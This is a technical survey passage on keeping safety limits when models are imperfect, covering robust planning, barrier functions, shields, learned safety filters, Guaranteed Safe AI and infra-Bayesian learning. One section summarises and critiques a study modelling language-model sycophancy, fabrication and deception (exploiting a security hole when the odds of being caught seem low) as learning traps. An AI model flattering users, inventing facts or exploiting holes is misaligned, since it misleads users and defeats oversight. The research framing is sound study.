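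This holds only if the new proposal comes from the same population as the old ones. A new planner, world model or reference policy changes that population. Searching for proposals with a high margin changes it in the worst direction.

The 5% is also a share of all proposals, not just the accepted ones. If the agent accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted proposals could be harmful without violating the guarantee. An engineer who wants to know how often accepted proposals are harmful has to measure that separately.

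### The price of small improvements

The number of real trials needed to confirm a small gain grows with the inverse square of the gain, whatever test is used. Suppose the reference action succeeds half the time, and a new action succeeds either 51% or 49% of the time. By the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, a test that is right 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 1,656 real trials. If the alternatives are 50.1% and 49.9%, the minimum is about 166,000.

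Reusing evidence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In one simulation, a single check of every action in every state took 664 trials and served 200 later comparisons, whereas testing each comparison afresh would have taken 350,400. But such a check requires an environment small enough to test completely and stable enough for the results to stay valid. With little data, the strictest version of the rule may permit no departures, leaving the agent with its reference policy.

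That outcome is safe only if the reference policy is safe. The car owner's habit of servicing the car when it rattles exceeds the limit on breakdowns that the relative's hospital visits require. Always servicing stays within the limit but earns less reward on average. An agent that accepts only proven gains in reward would therefore reject always servicing, the only one of the three policies that stays within the limit, and more data would make it more certain to do so.

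## Keeping hard safety limits with an imperfect model

An agent can keep a hard limit with a false model if the model allows everything the real system can do, as well as things it can't. Engineers call such a model an over-approximation. Suppose a vehicle is moving towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, and its real brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a), so this one needs 40 m.

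| Braking rate in the model | Distance the planner leaves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 m/s² | 25 m | The vehicle hits the obstacle at 12 m/s |
| Anything from 4 to 9 m/s² | 50 m | The vehicle stops with 10 m to spare |

The second model is still the safe one, even though it is so vague that its stopping distances run from 22 to 50 m. The true rate lies within its range of rates, and the planner assumes the worst one. As with uncertainty sets, searching through more plans doesn't weaken the guarantee.

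### What carries over to the real system

An over-approximation includes every path the real system can take, so if no path in the model reaches a forbidden state, no real path does either. *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014) proves a version of this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A model simulates the real system if it can match every step the real system takes. Such a model can reach any forbidden state that the real system can, so if the model is safe, the real system is too.

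The argument doesn't work for claims that some path reaches the goal. The model with the range of 4 to 9 m/s² includes a path on which the vehicle stops after 22 m, so a planner could conclude that the vehicle can stop at a line 30 m ahead. The real vehicle would overshoot the line by 10 m. To avoid this kind of error, *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses two models of the same software. The "may" model contains all real behaviour and possibly some that never happens, while the "must" model contains only behaviour that is sure to exist. To promise that a goal is reachable, an engineer needs either a path to it in the "must" model or a "may" model in which every path reaches it. For example, an engineer can safely promise that the vehicle will stop within 50 m, because it does so on every path in the model.

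The planner also mustn't treat an uncertain quantity as something it can choose. The agent chooses how hard to press the pedal, but not how well the brakes respond. A planner that searches over both will pick the path where the brakes deliver 9 m/s² and classify the plan as safe.

Over-approximation can lead to the wrong conclusion that a safe system is unsafe, as *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) notes. With a gap of 45 m, the model predicts a possible crash, although the real vehicle would stop in 40 m. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* addresses the same problem in software, where a proof in the abstract model is valid for the real program but a failure found there may not be. Its method is to check the failure and, if it is spurious, make the model more precise. For the vehicle, this could mean testing the brakes. If the tests justify a minimum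 deceleration of 4.5 m/s², the worst stopping distance falls to 44.4 m and the 45 m gap is provably enough.

### Fitting the model around the data

Engineers rarely know the right range in advance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an ordinary model and add disturbances of unknown size. They then compute how large those disturbances must be for the model to cover every recording, while keeping its range of predictions small. "Cover" can mean three things:

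| Relation | What the model has to reproduce | What carries over to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured output, one time step at a time | Outputs that the model can't reach |
| Trace conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs | Rules about the order of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Each sequence of states and outputs together | Rules about the states as well |

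In a variation on their pendulum example, the model's pendulum gets a push to the left or right and is still on that side at the next reading. The real pendulum always changes sides between the two readings. The model allows each reading on its own, so it has reachset conformance. But the statement "the pendulum never changes sides" is true only in the model. A safety limit on a sequence of events, such as "never accelerate right after a warning", therefore requires at least trace conformance.

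Recordings can't show that a model covers behaviour nobody has recorded. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee instead and demonstrates the method on a car brake. The researchers recorded eight braking runs at different temperatures with dry, wet and corroded disks. A single conventional model fitted to six of the runs had a mean squared pressure error more than seven times that of any model fitted to one run. A model with disturbance ranges, fitted to the same six runs, predicted output ranges that also contained the other two runs.

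Under some technical conditions, the expected chance that the model will enclose a new run is at least

1 − (number of fitted quantities)/(number of recorded runs + 1).

With six fitted quantities, six runs guarantee only 14%, and a 99% guarantee takes 599 runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that practically useful guarantees would need considerably more than their eight runs. The new run must also come from the same population as the recorded ones. All eight used the same pressure command, so the guarantee wouldn't extend to gentler braking. If a supplier changes the brake pads, engineers can widen the ranges by judgement, but they have no statistical guarantee until they record new runs.

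This kind of guarantee supports a hard limit with a stated probability. If the model encloses 99% of runs and none of its paths breaks the limit, at most 1% of runs can break it.

### Margins, barriers and safe sets

Once engineers have a bound on the error, they need a controller that uses it to keep the agent in a safe set, made up of states from which it can avoid the forbidden states for as long as the limit applies. Checking only whether the present state is forbidden isn't enough, because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 10 m away hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash.

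The simplest defence against model error is a safety margin. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) gives the rule that if the real system stays within a distance ε of the model, and every state the model can reach is more than ε from the forbidden states, the real system is safe. Keeping ε small is difficult when errors accumulate.

Tube-based predictive control uses feedback to keep a system within hard safety limits when its model is imperfect. Suppose a robot has to stay within 1 m of the middle of a corridor, and each step may take it up to 10 cm away from where its model predicts. Without corrections, these errors could add up to 1 m in ten steps. If a feedback controller removes half of any deviation from the plan at every step, the deviation can never exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 cm. The robot's real path stays in a "tube" around the plan, so the planner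 only has to keep the plan within 80 cm of the middle and hold some motor power in reserve for the corrections. The guarantee assumes that the one-step error is at most 10 cm everywhere the robot can go. On a wet patch where the error is 20 cm, the deviation could grow to 40 cm and take the robot over the limit.

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single number h, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. For the vehicle at a distance d from the obstacle, one choice is

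h = d − v²/(2 × 4),

the distance left over after braking at the worst rate in the model. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a smooth h of this kind describes a set the system can stay in if, at every point on the boundary, some action keeps h from falling. This spares the engineer from checking every possible path. When the vehicle brakes fully at a true rate b, h changes at the rate v × (b/4 − 1), so it doesn't fall as long as b is at least 4. If the engineer had used 8 in the formula instead, h would fall by 7.5 m per second at 20 m/s with the real brakes, and the vehicle would leave the supposedly safe set.

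A filter built on a barrier function h changes the proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast h can fall. For a robot approaching a wall, with h as the distance in metres, the filter might allow a speed of h metres per second. The robot then slows as it gets closer and never touches the wall. But if a sloping floor can add 0.2 m/s, the robot may still be moving when it reaches the wall. Subtracting 0.2 m/s from the permitted speed prevents this, provided that the robot can back away when the result is negative. The engineer has to know the largest possible error in the rate at which h changes, because a margin of 0.2 m/s is too small if the slope can add 0.3 m/s.

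Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, so an engineer doesn't have to guess a suitable h. For each state, it finds the smallest distance the system would reach from the forbidden region under the best possible control. This distance is the state's safety value, and the state is safe if the value isn't negative. The basic calculation assumes the dynamics are known exactly. To allow for error, engineers add an opponent that picks the worst disturbance from a stated range at every moment. For the braking vehicle with rates from 4 to 9, the safety value is the same d − v²/8.

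Reachability finds the largest safe set, so it restricts the agent least, but the calculation quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. The tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues uses a car on a race track with five state variables. A grid with 50 values for each variable has about 312 million points, and with ten variables it would have nearly 100 quadrillion. Barrier functions take much less computation to use when a formula is available, but limits on the available actions make them harder to design. For larger systems the tutorial recommends learning the function with a neural network, which makes the filter depend on the network's errors as well as the model's.

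A safety filter also needs a fallback policy to take over when it rejects an action. A reachability filter can leave the agent alone until the agent reaches the edge of the safe set and then switch abruptly to the fallback, which may cause jerky motion if the planner keeps steering back to the edge. A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly. With either method, the margin has to cover the largest error that can occur, so engineers can't set it from the average prediction error they usually measure during training.

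### Limits that hold for every model in a set

When the environment is random, a robust constrained MDP combines a limit with the worst-case planning described earlier. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, define the problem in terms of expected totals. Written with costs, it is:

maximise the worst-case expected reward, subject to worst-case expected cost ≤ budget.

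The model that gives a policy its lowest reward can differ from the model that gives it its highest cost. A policy is acceptable only if its cost stays within the budget under every model in the set.

However, a limit on expected cost is not always a hard limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per failure, the machine that fails with probability 0.001 per step has an expected cost of about 0.09. It would satisfy a budget of 0.1, even though it will probably fail within 1,000 steps. To turn the budget into a limit on the probability of failure, the engineer has to count each failure once, without discounting, over a stated period.

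*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest cost along a path instead of the total, so low costs at other steps cannot make up for one catastrophic step. The paper proves that the method's ideal solution exceeds the limit by at most a chosen ε. But the method calculates peak cost as an average over possible next states, which equals the true peak only when the environment is deterministic. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to a cost of 100 and otherwise leads to zero cost, its averaged peak is 1, so the method would accept it under a limit of 2.

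These problems are also harder to solve than ordinary constrained ones. The usual approach replaces the limit with a penalty and adjusts the penalty until the policy complies. Ma and colleagues give a two-state example in which the best penalised value differs from the best constrained value for every penalty. The standard justification for penalty methods therefore no longer applies, though they may still find a good policy in a particular case. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) shows that such a method can get stuck when improving the reward and reducing the cost require opposite changes to the policy. The paper's algorithm improves one or the other at each step, and was the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for these problems. The number of worst-case evaluations grows roughly with 1/ε⁴, where ε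 is the allowed error, so ten times the precision takes about 10,000 times as many evaluations.

A shield enforces the safety limit separately from the learning algorithm by restricting the agent's actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build one from sampled transitions in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first construct a set of models that contains the true one with a stated confidence. The shield then tracks a violation budget, which is how much probability of breaking the limit the agent is still allowed.

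Suppose the risk limit is 1% and the data put an action's immediate risk between 0.2% and 0.5%. The shield counts this as 0.5%. If nothing goes wrong, about 0.5% of the allowed risk is left, and from then on the agent may take an action only if some way of continuing keeps the worst-case risk within that amount. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for all models in the set. The guarantee also holds while the agent is still learning. They found that shields that use only a best estimate of each probability can let the agent exceed the limit.

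A shield can't make up for a lack of data. The car owner had too few records to certify a 75% chance of a year without a breakdown, so a shield built on them would permit no policy. Certifying that chance would require the upper estimate of the monthly breakdown risk after a service to fall from 3% to below 2.4%. If the true risk is 2%, reaching that estimate takes about 5,500 months of records.

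### A filter that learns from its own mistakes

Robots that work from camera images have no short list of state variables and no formula for their dynamics. A newer kind of filter instead uses a learned world model, which compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Engineers train the safety value on trajectories that the model generates, so a model that is too optimistic produces a filter that intervenes too late. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure when components share data and representations. If the planner and the filter rely on the same model, one mistake in it can disable both.

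Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the errors that the robot observes while it is acting. At every step the filter does the following:

1. It compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the new camera image.
2. It uses recent differences between the two to set a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
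4. If that value is too low, it replaces the proposed action with one from a fallback policy.

The filter starts with the maximum radius. Afterwards, the radius tends to grow when errors exceed it and shrink when they don't.

In the clearest demonstration, a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of its training data. UNISafe, a rival filter, measures disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. The predictors all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi, another rival, checks whether the safety values are consistent with one another, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model. The observed prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, so Cao and Bansal's filter widened its set and steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

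Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then made the model's predictions worse by changing its time step or delaying its images. Their filter still completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that doesn't adapt. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because after it pulled the arm back, the policy doing the task had to resume from a position it hadn't been trained on. They consider an unfinished task better than a failure, which is irreversible.

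A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the new filter rescued twice as many as the best rival. However, the proposed actions came from recordings and didn't respond to the filter's interventions, so the runs couldn't show the kind of stalling seen in the simulation.

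Cao and Bansal say that their filter is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after it detects an error, so it can't prevent a permanent failure that comes without warning. Their theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, it gives a 75% probability that this happens in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them different. In step 1, the system infers the current state partly from the model's prediction, which weakens the comparison between the two.

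### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to advanced AI in general. The approach combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may show that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. The world model has to include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

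They argue that testing alone isn't enough for dangerous systems, because testers can miss serious faults and conditions change after deployment. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better structural theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The proof's value depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches from level 0, with no explicit world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained black-box simulator, like the one in Cao and Bansal's filter, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At level 4, the model has been proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule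 is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

The main objection is that nobody can validate such a model for an open setting like an economy or a city. An over-approximation is safe only if it leaves out nothing that matters, and no amount of data can establish that when new situations keep arising. Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

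One way to keep a hard safety limit with an imperfect model is to include the model's uncertainty in the safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but long plans need a very small ε. With an ε of 0.001, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which requires knowing how often the model is wrong.

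They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support, but not for the rare and irreversible events that matter most here. A dangerous AI can also manage with a narrower model than the verifier. It needs only one plan that works, so its model has to be accurate only about the few things that plan involves, whereas the verifier has to rule out every path to harm.

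Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because other people can then check them. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and an explicit model with a proof attached may inspire more confidence than it deserves.

Human behaviour is too complex to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a whole set of behaviours and a proof that covers all of them. Covering them all requires caution. If a pedestrian might step out 5 m ahead at any moment, a vehicle that can count on braking at only 4 m/s² has to stay below 23 km/h. Narrowing the set allows the vehicle to go faster, but the proof then assumes that pedestrians never do anything outside the set.

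The guarantees in the 2026 work on brakes, shields and vehicles are for bounded systems and require known dynamics, a finite description of what matters for safety, or new runs that resemble the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal's robot, which has to interpret camera images, has no such guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues expected automated theorem proving to make the verifier's work easier. A better prover can prove that a plan is safe according to the model, but not that the model covers the real world.

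A more modest version is to prove safety only where the model is reliable and to include staying there in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for theories of physics. For the vehicle, the proof might cover only dry roads, and the specification would require the vehicle to stay on them. The vehicle would then need a reliable way to tell when the road is no longer dry.

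## Learning when none of the agent's models is true

The guarantees for worst-case planning and over-approximation hold only if the agent's models allow for what really happens. In an open setting such as a city, an engineer often can't promise that. Continued learning doesn't solve this by itself, because it only shifts the agent's belief among the models it already has.

### Where a Bayesian agent ends up

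A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate model. Each observation then multiplies the odds between any two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that observation. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when no candidate is true, the agent's belief concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence, the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over real outcomes. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds between two models changes, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Even a small difference adds up, so the closer model ends up with almost all the probability.

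The closest model can still be a bad basis for decisions. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can bet on a coin. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and not betting earns nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's only two models put that chance at 90% and 40%. Their divergences from the true distribution are 0.31 and 0.08, so the 40% model is closer. If the agent starts with equal belief in both and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds become about ten billion to one in favour of the 40% model, and more tosses make the agent more certain of it. The agent therefore bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average, when betting on heads would have earned 0.2.

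The agent's bets don't affect how this coin lands, but an agent's actions usually affect which data it sees. The model closest to the truth on that data then depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on which model it believes. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) call a single agent's action a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best action under some belief that gives weight only to the models closest to the truth on the data that action produces. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

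In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the data can contradict the agent's model at every step, but the agent keeps the model because the other candidates fit even worse. A self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the owner who services the car at every rattle, is the special case in which the model fits the data perfectly.

### A trap and a cycle

Suppose action 1 earns 5 on average and action 2 earns 4, and both rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1. A model's divergence is then half the squared error in its predicted mean. The agent has two models, A and B, and always takes the action with the higher expected reward.

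| | Prediction for action 1 (truly 5) | Prediction for action 2 (truly 4) | Best action in the model | Divergence on data from action 1 | Divergence on data from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, model A | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Trap, model B | 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Cycle, model A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cycle, model B | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the trap, taking action 2 produces data that favour model A, which recommends action 2. The agent takes this action whenever it gives A a probability above 70%. If it starts at 80%, a typical result multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 6.5, so after ten results the agent is practically certain of A and keeps losing 1 per step for ever. The agent can escape if its first result is below about 3.0, which has a 17% chance. That lowers its belief in A enough to make it try action 1. The new data then favour B, and the agent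 usually stays with the better action.

The agent still settles on model A if it experiments only occasionally. If it takes action 1 at random in 10% of steps, model A's average divergence is 0.31 and model B's is 1.81. B would fit better only if the agent took action 1 more than half the time. The experiments show that action 1 earns about 5, but the agent can use them only to choose between A and B, and B's large error about action 2 outweighs its accuracy about action 1. An agent that had no model and kept a separate average for each action would find the better action.

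In the cycle, each action produces data that favour the model under which the other action is better. Neither action alone is an equilibrium, so the agent switches every few steps, spends about half its time on each and earns 4.5 on average. An equal mixture of the two is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, since the definition also covers mixtures. Under this mixture, both models fit equally badly, and an agent that gives A a probability of two thirds is indifferent between the actions.

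Adding the true model, which predicts 5 and 4, would end both the trap and the cycle. Its divergence is zero on any data, so the agent would eventually adopt it and take action 1.

### Sycophancy and deception as equilibria

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that equilibria of this kind explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive, and why further training often fails to stop this behavior.

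Their model of sycophancy concerns an assistant whose user is wrong about something. The user approves with probability p_S if the assistant agrees and with probability p_H if it honestly corrects the mistake. The assistant's models have only one adjustable number, θ. They give agreement a probability θ of approval and correction a probability 1 − θ, so the assistant can't represent a user who likes both. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

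θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 90% of corrections (p_H = 0.9) and 60% of agreements (p_S = 0.6). An assistant that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting. One that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, which is the trap again, and any assistant that starts out agreeing more than 80% of the time falls into it. If users approve of only 40% of corrections and 20% of agreements, the assistant cycles between agreeing and correcting. It is certain to settle on correcting only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. An assistant that could learn the two rates separately would need only p_H to be higher than p_S. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to invented facts, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

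In one model of deception, an honest report earns 10, while exploiting a security hole earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught. The exploit is better than honesty only if the risk of getting caught is below 45%. The agent's beliefs about this risk are limited to a fixed interval. If the interval runs from 0% to 10% and the true risk is 90%, the closest belief available is 10%, so the agent expects to earn 80 from each exploit, loses 80 on average, and never stops. If the whole interval lies above 45%, the agent is always honest. If the interval includes 45% and the true risk is higher, an agent that tries the exploit learns to stop. But an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk, so nothing prevents it from holding a belief that would justify trying the exploit.

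Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano. In each run, a model made 50 choices, with its last ten choices and rewards in the prompt. In the sycophancy test, the models mostly corrected the user when only corrections earned high rewards and mostly agreed when only agreement did. When both earned high rewards, results varied widely between runs, and when both earned low rewards, the models switched most often. In the deception test, models prompted to be overconfident exploited almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught, while models prompted to be pessimistic almost never did, even when there was no risk. They conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and not on the size of its rewards, and that the results definitively rule out explanations in which agents have correct models.

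The experiments don't support such strong conclusions. In the deception test, the prompts supplied the model's beliefs. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that kept exploiting was following instructions. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its beliefs.

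The sycophancy prompt didn't dictate a belief, so that test is more informative. But a much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern. It gives long runs of either action when both usually succeed and constant switching when both usually fail. This rule has no world model to misspecify. The experiments also involved no training, so they provide little evidence about how training produces flattery. The equations are correct for an agent with this one-number view of its users, but the experiments don't establish that language models have such a view.

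As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose restricting an agent's possible beliefs so that none of them could justify an unsafe action. How tight the restriction must be depends on the reward for a successful exploit. If that reward were 1,000 instead of 100, exploiting would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%. An agent that cannot believe the risk is below 50% would be honest when the reward is 100 but might exploit when it is 1,000. The designer therefore has to know the largest reward for an exploit that the agent will encounter.

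The paper also proposes calling an AI safe if no unsafe action can persist as the agent learns. It criticises the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues for checking a fixed policy against a model that may be wrong. The criticism is fair for agents that keep learning, but working out which actions can persist usually requires knowing the true environment.

### A bad prior can be enough

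An agent can also behave badly forever when one of its models is true. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives some prior probability to every computable environment, so it is never misspecified in a computable world. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable world.

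Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that whether the Bayesian agent AIXI learns to act well depends on its prior. Their "dogmatic" prior makes AIXI follow any given computable policy, however poor, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. It gives a high probability to worlds where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 per step, and the agent assigns a 90% probability to earning nothing after a departure and a 10% probability to earning 1 per step. Departing then has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never departs and never finds out that the danger doesn't exist.

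Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes two more bad priors. One makes all actions look equally good to an agent that cares only about a limited number of steps. The other stops a computable version of AIXI from acting.

Exploration can help here, unlike in the trap, because the true model is among those the agent considers. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a model at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Sooner or later it draws a model in which departing is harmless, and tests it. But if departing leads to ruin, the agent learns this by being ruined, so the method doesn't suit an agent with a hard limit on permanent harm.

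### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, starts from the assumption that no agent can have a complete true model of a world more complex than itself. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An agent can work only with hypotheses simpler than itself, so none of them describes a world that contains the agent or others equally complex.

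An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit in a sequence is 0 consists of all distributions in which those bits are 0. The other bits can be anything, including a sequence no program could predict. The agent has a prior over many such hypotheses. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under each hypothesis and averages these figures, weighted by the prior. It then picks the policy with the highest average. If the agent can bet on the bits, it bets on the predictable ones. Any bet on the others loses in the worst case, so it doesn't bet on them unless another hypothesis gives it a reason to.

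Robust MDPs use the same worst-case rule with a single set of models. An infra-Bayesian agent has many sets and learns which ones to rely on.

Such hypotheses can remove the trap. Model B was nearly right about action 1 but lost all credibility because of its error about action 2. Suppose the agent also considers a hypothesis that says action 1 earns at least 4.8 on average and assumes nothing about action 2. This hypothesis is true, though far from a complete model, and results from action 2 can't count against it. An agent that learns to do at least as well as each true hypothesis guarantees can't stay with action 2, which earns only 4.

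A vaguer hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the agent instead has models A and B with every prediction widened by 2 in each direction, so that both are now true. The best worst-case reward is 2.5 under the widened A and 3.5 under the widened B. Always taking action 2 earns more than either figure, so an agent that never does anything else still meets the guarantee.

The agent also needs a new way to update its beliefs. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, P and Q. An offer has a 50% chance of arriving under P and a 1% chance under Q. If no offer arrives, the agent gets 5 under either distribution. Accepting an offer is worth 10 under P and 0 under Q, while declining is worth 4 under both. Before it knows whether an offer will arrive, the agent should plan to accept, because its worst-case expected payoff is 4.95 if it accepts and 4.5 if it declines.

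When an offer arrives, an agent that updates P and Q separately by Bayes' rule gives Q as much weight as P, even though the offer was very unlikely under Q. Accepting then has a worst case of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and declines. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal because the agent keeps track of how likely the observation was under each distribution and how much the outcomes that didn't happen would have contributed to the expected reward.

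### What the theory guarantees

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) compare an agent's reward with the highest reward it could guarantee under each true hypothesis. Each hypothesis allows a set of distributions, and the environment may choose any distribution in that set each round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. Regret is the agent's total shortfall from the guaranteed reward. In the problems they study, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large.

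The prediction method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecasts when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually win more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. Another bettor profits when forecasts of reward are too optimistic, so for the same reason they can't stay too optimistic.

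One result covers linear bandits, in which the agent makes a single choice per round and the hypotheses form a space with a limited number of dimensions. It improves the regret bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions. The other covers robust MDPs with a limited number of states, played in episodes. It improves on earlier work only when there are many episodes. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, it would take about 40 million episodes, judging by the formulas and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

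These guarantees still require at least one true hypothesis. This is much weaker than requiring a true model, but someone has to supply hypotheses that are both true and informative. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for robust MDPs isn't computationally efficient. And because every episode starts afresh, the result doesn't cover mistakes that the agent can't recover from.

### A first implementation

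*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and an unknown process picks new probabilities at every step. The agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees it at least a 40% chance of a payout. It does so even if the first arm keeps paying more, because an adversary could be luring it to switch. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this test doesn't show much of an advantage.

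In a more informative test, one arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
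| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without being told how common the danger was. In the mostly safe setting, it avoided all catastrophes, but its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The better choice depends on whether the engineer cares more about average reward or a hard limit on catastrophes. The Bayesian agents had the risky world among their candidates but gave it the wrong probability, so the test doesn't examine an agent with no true model.

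The implementation handles only stateless problems, where actions don't affect later situations, and only small sets of hypotheses with a limited number of outcomes. Its regret also grows in proportion to time, which falls short of the theoretical guarantee. Aryal and colleagues leave to future work the multi-step decisions that world models are meant for.

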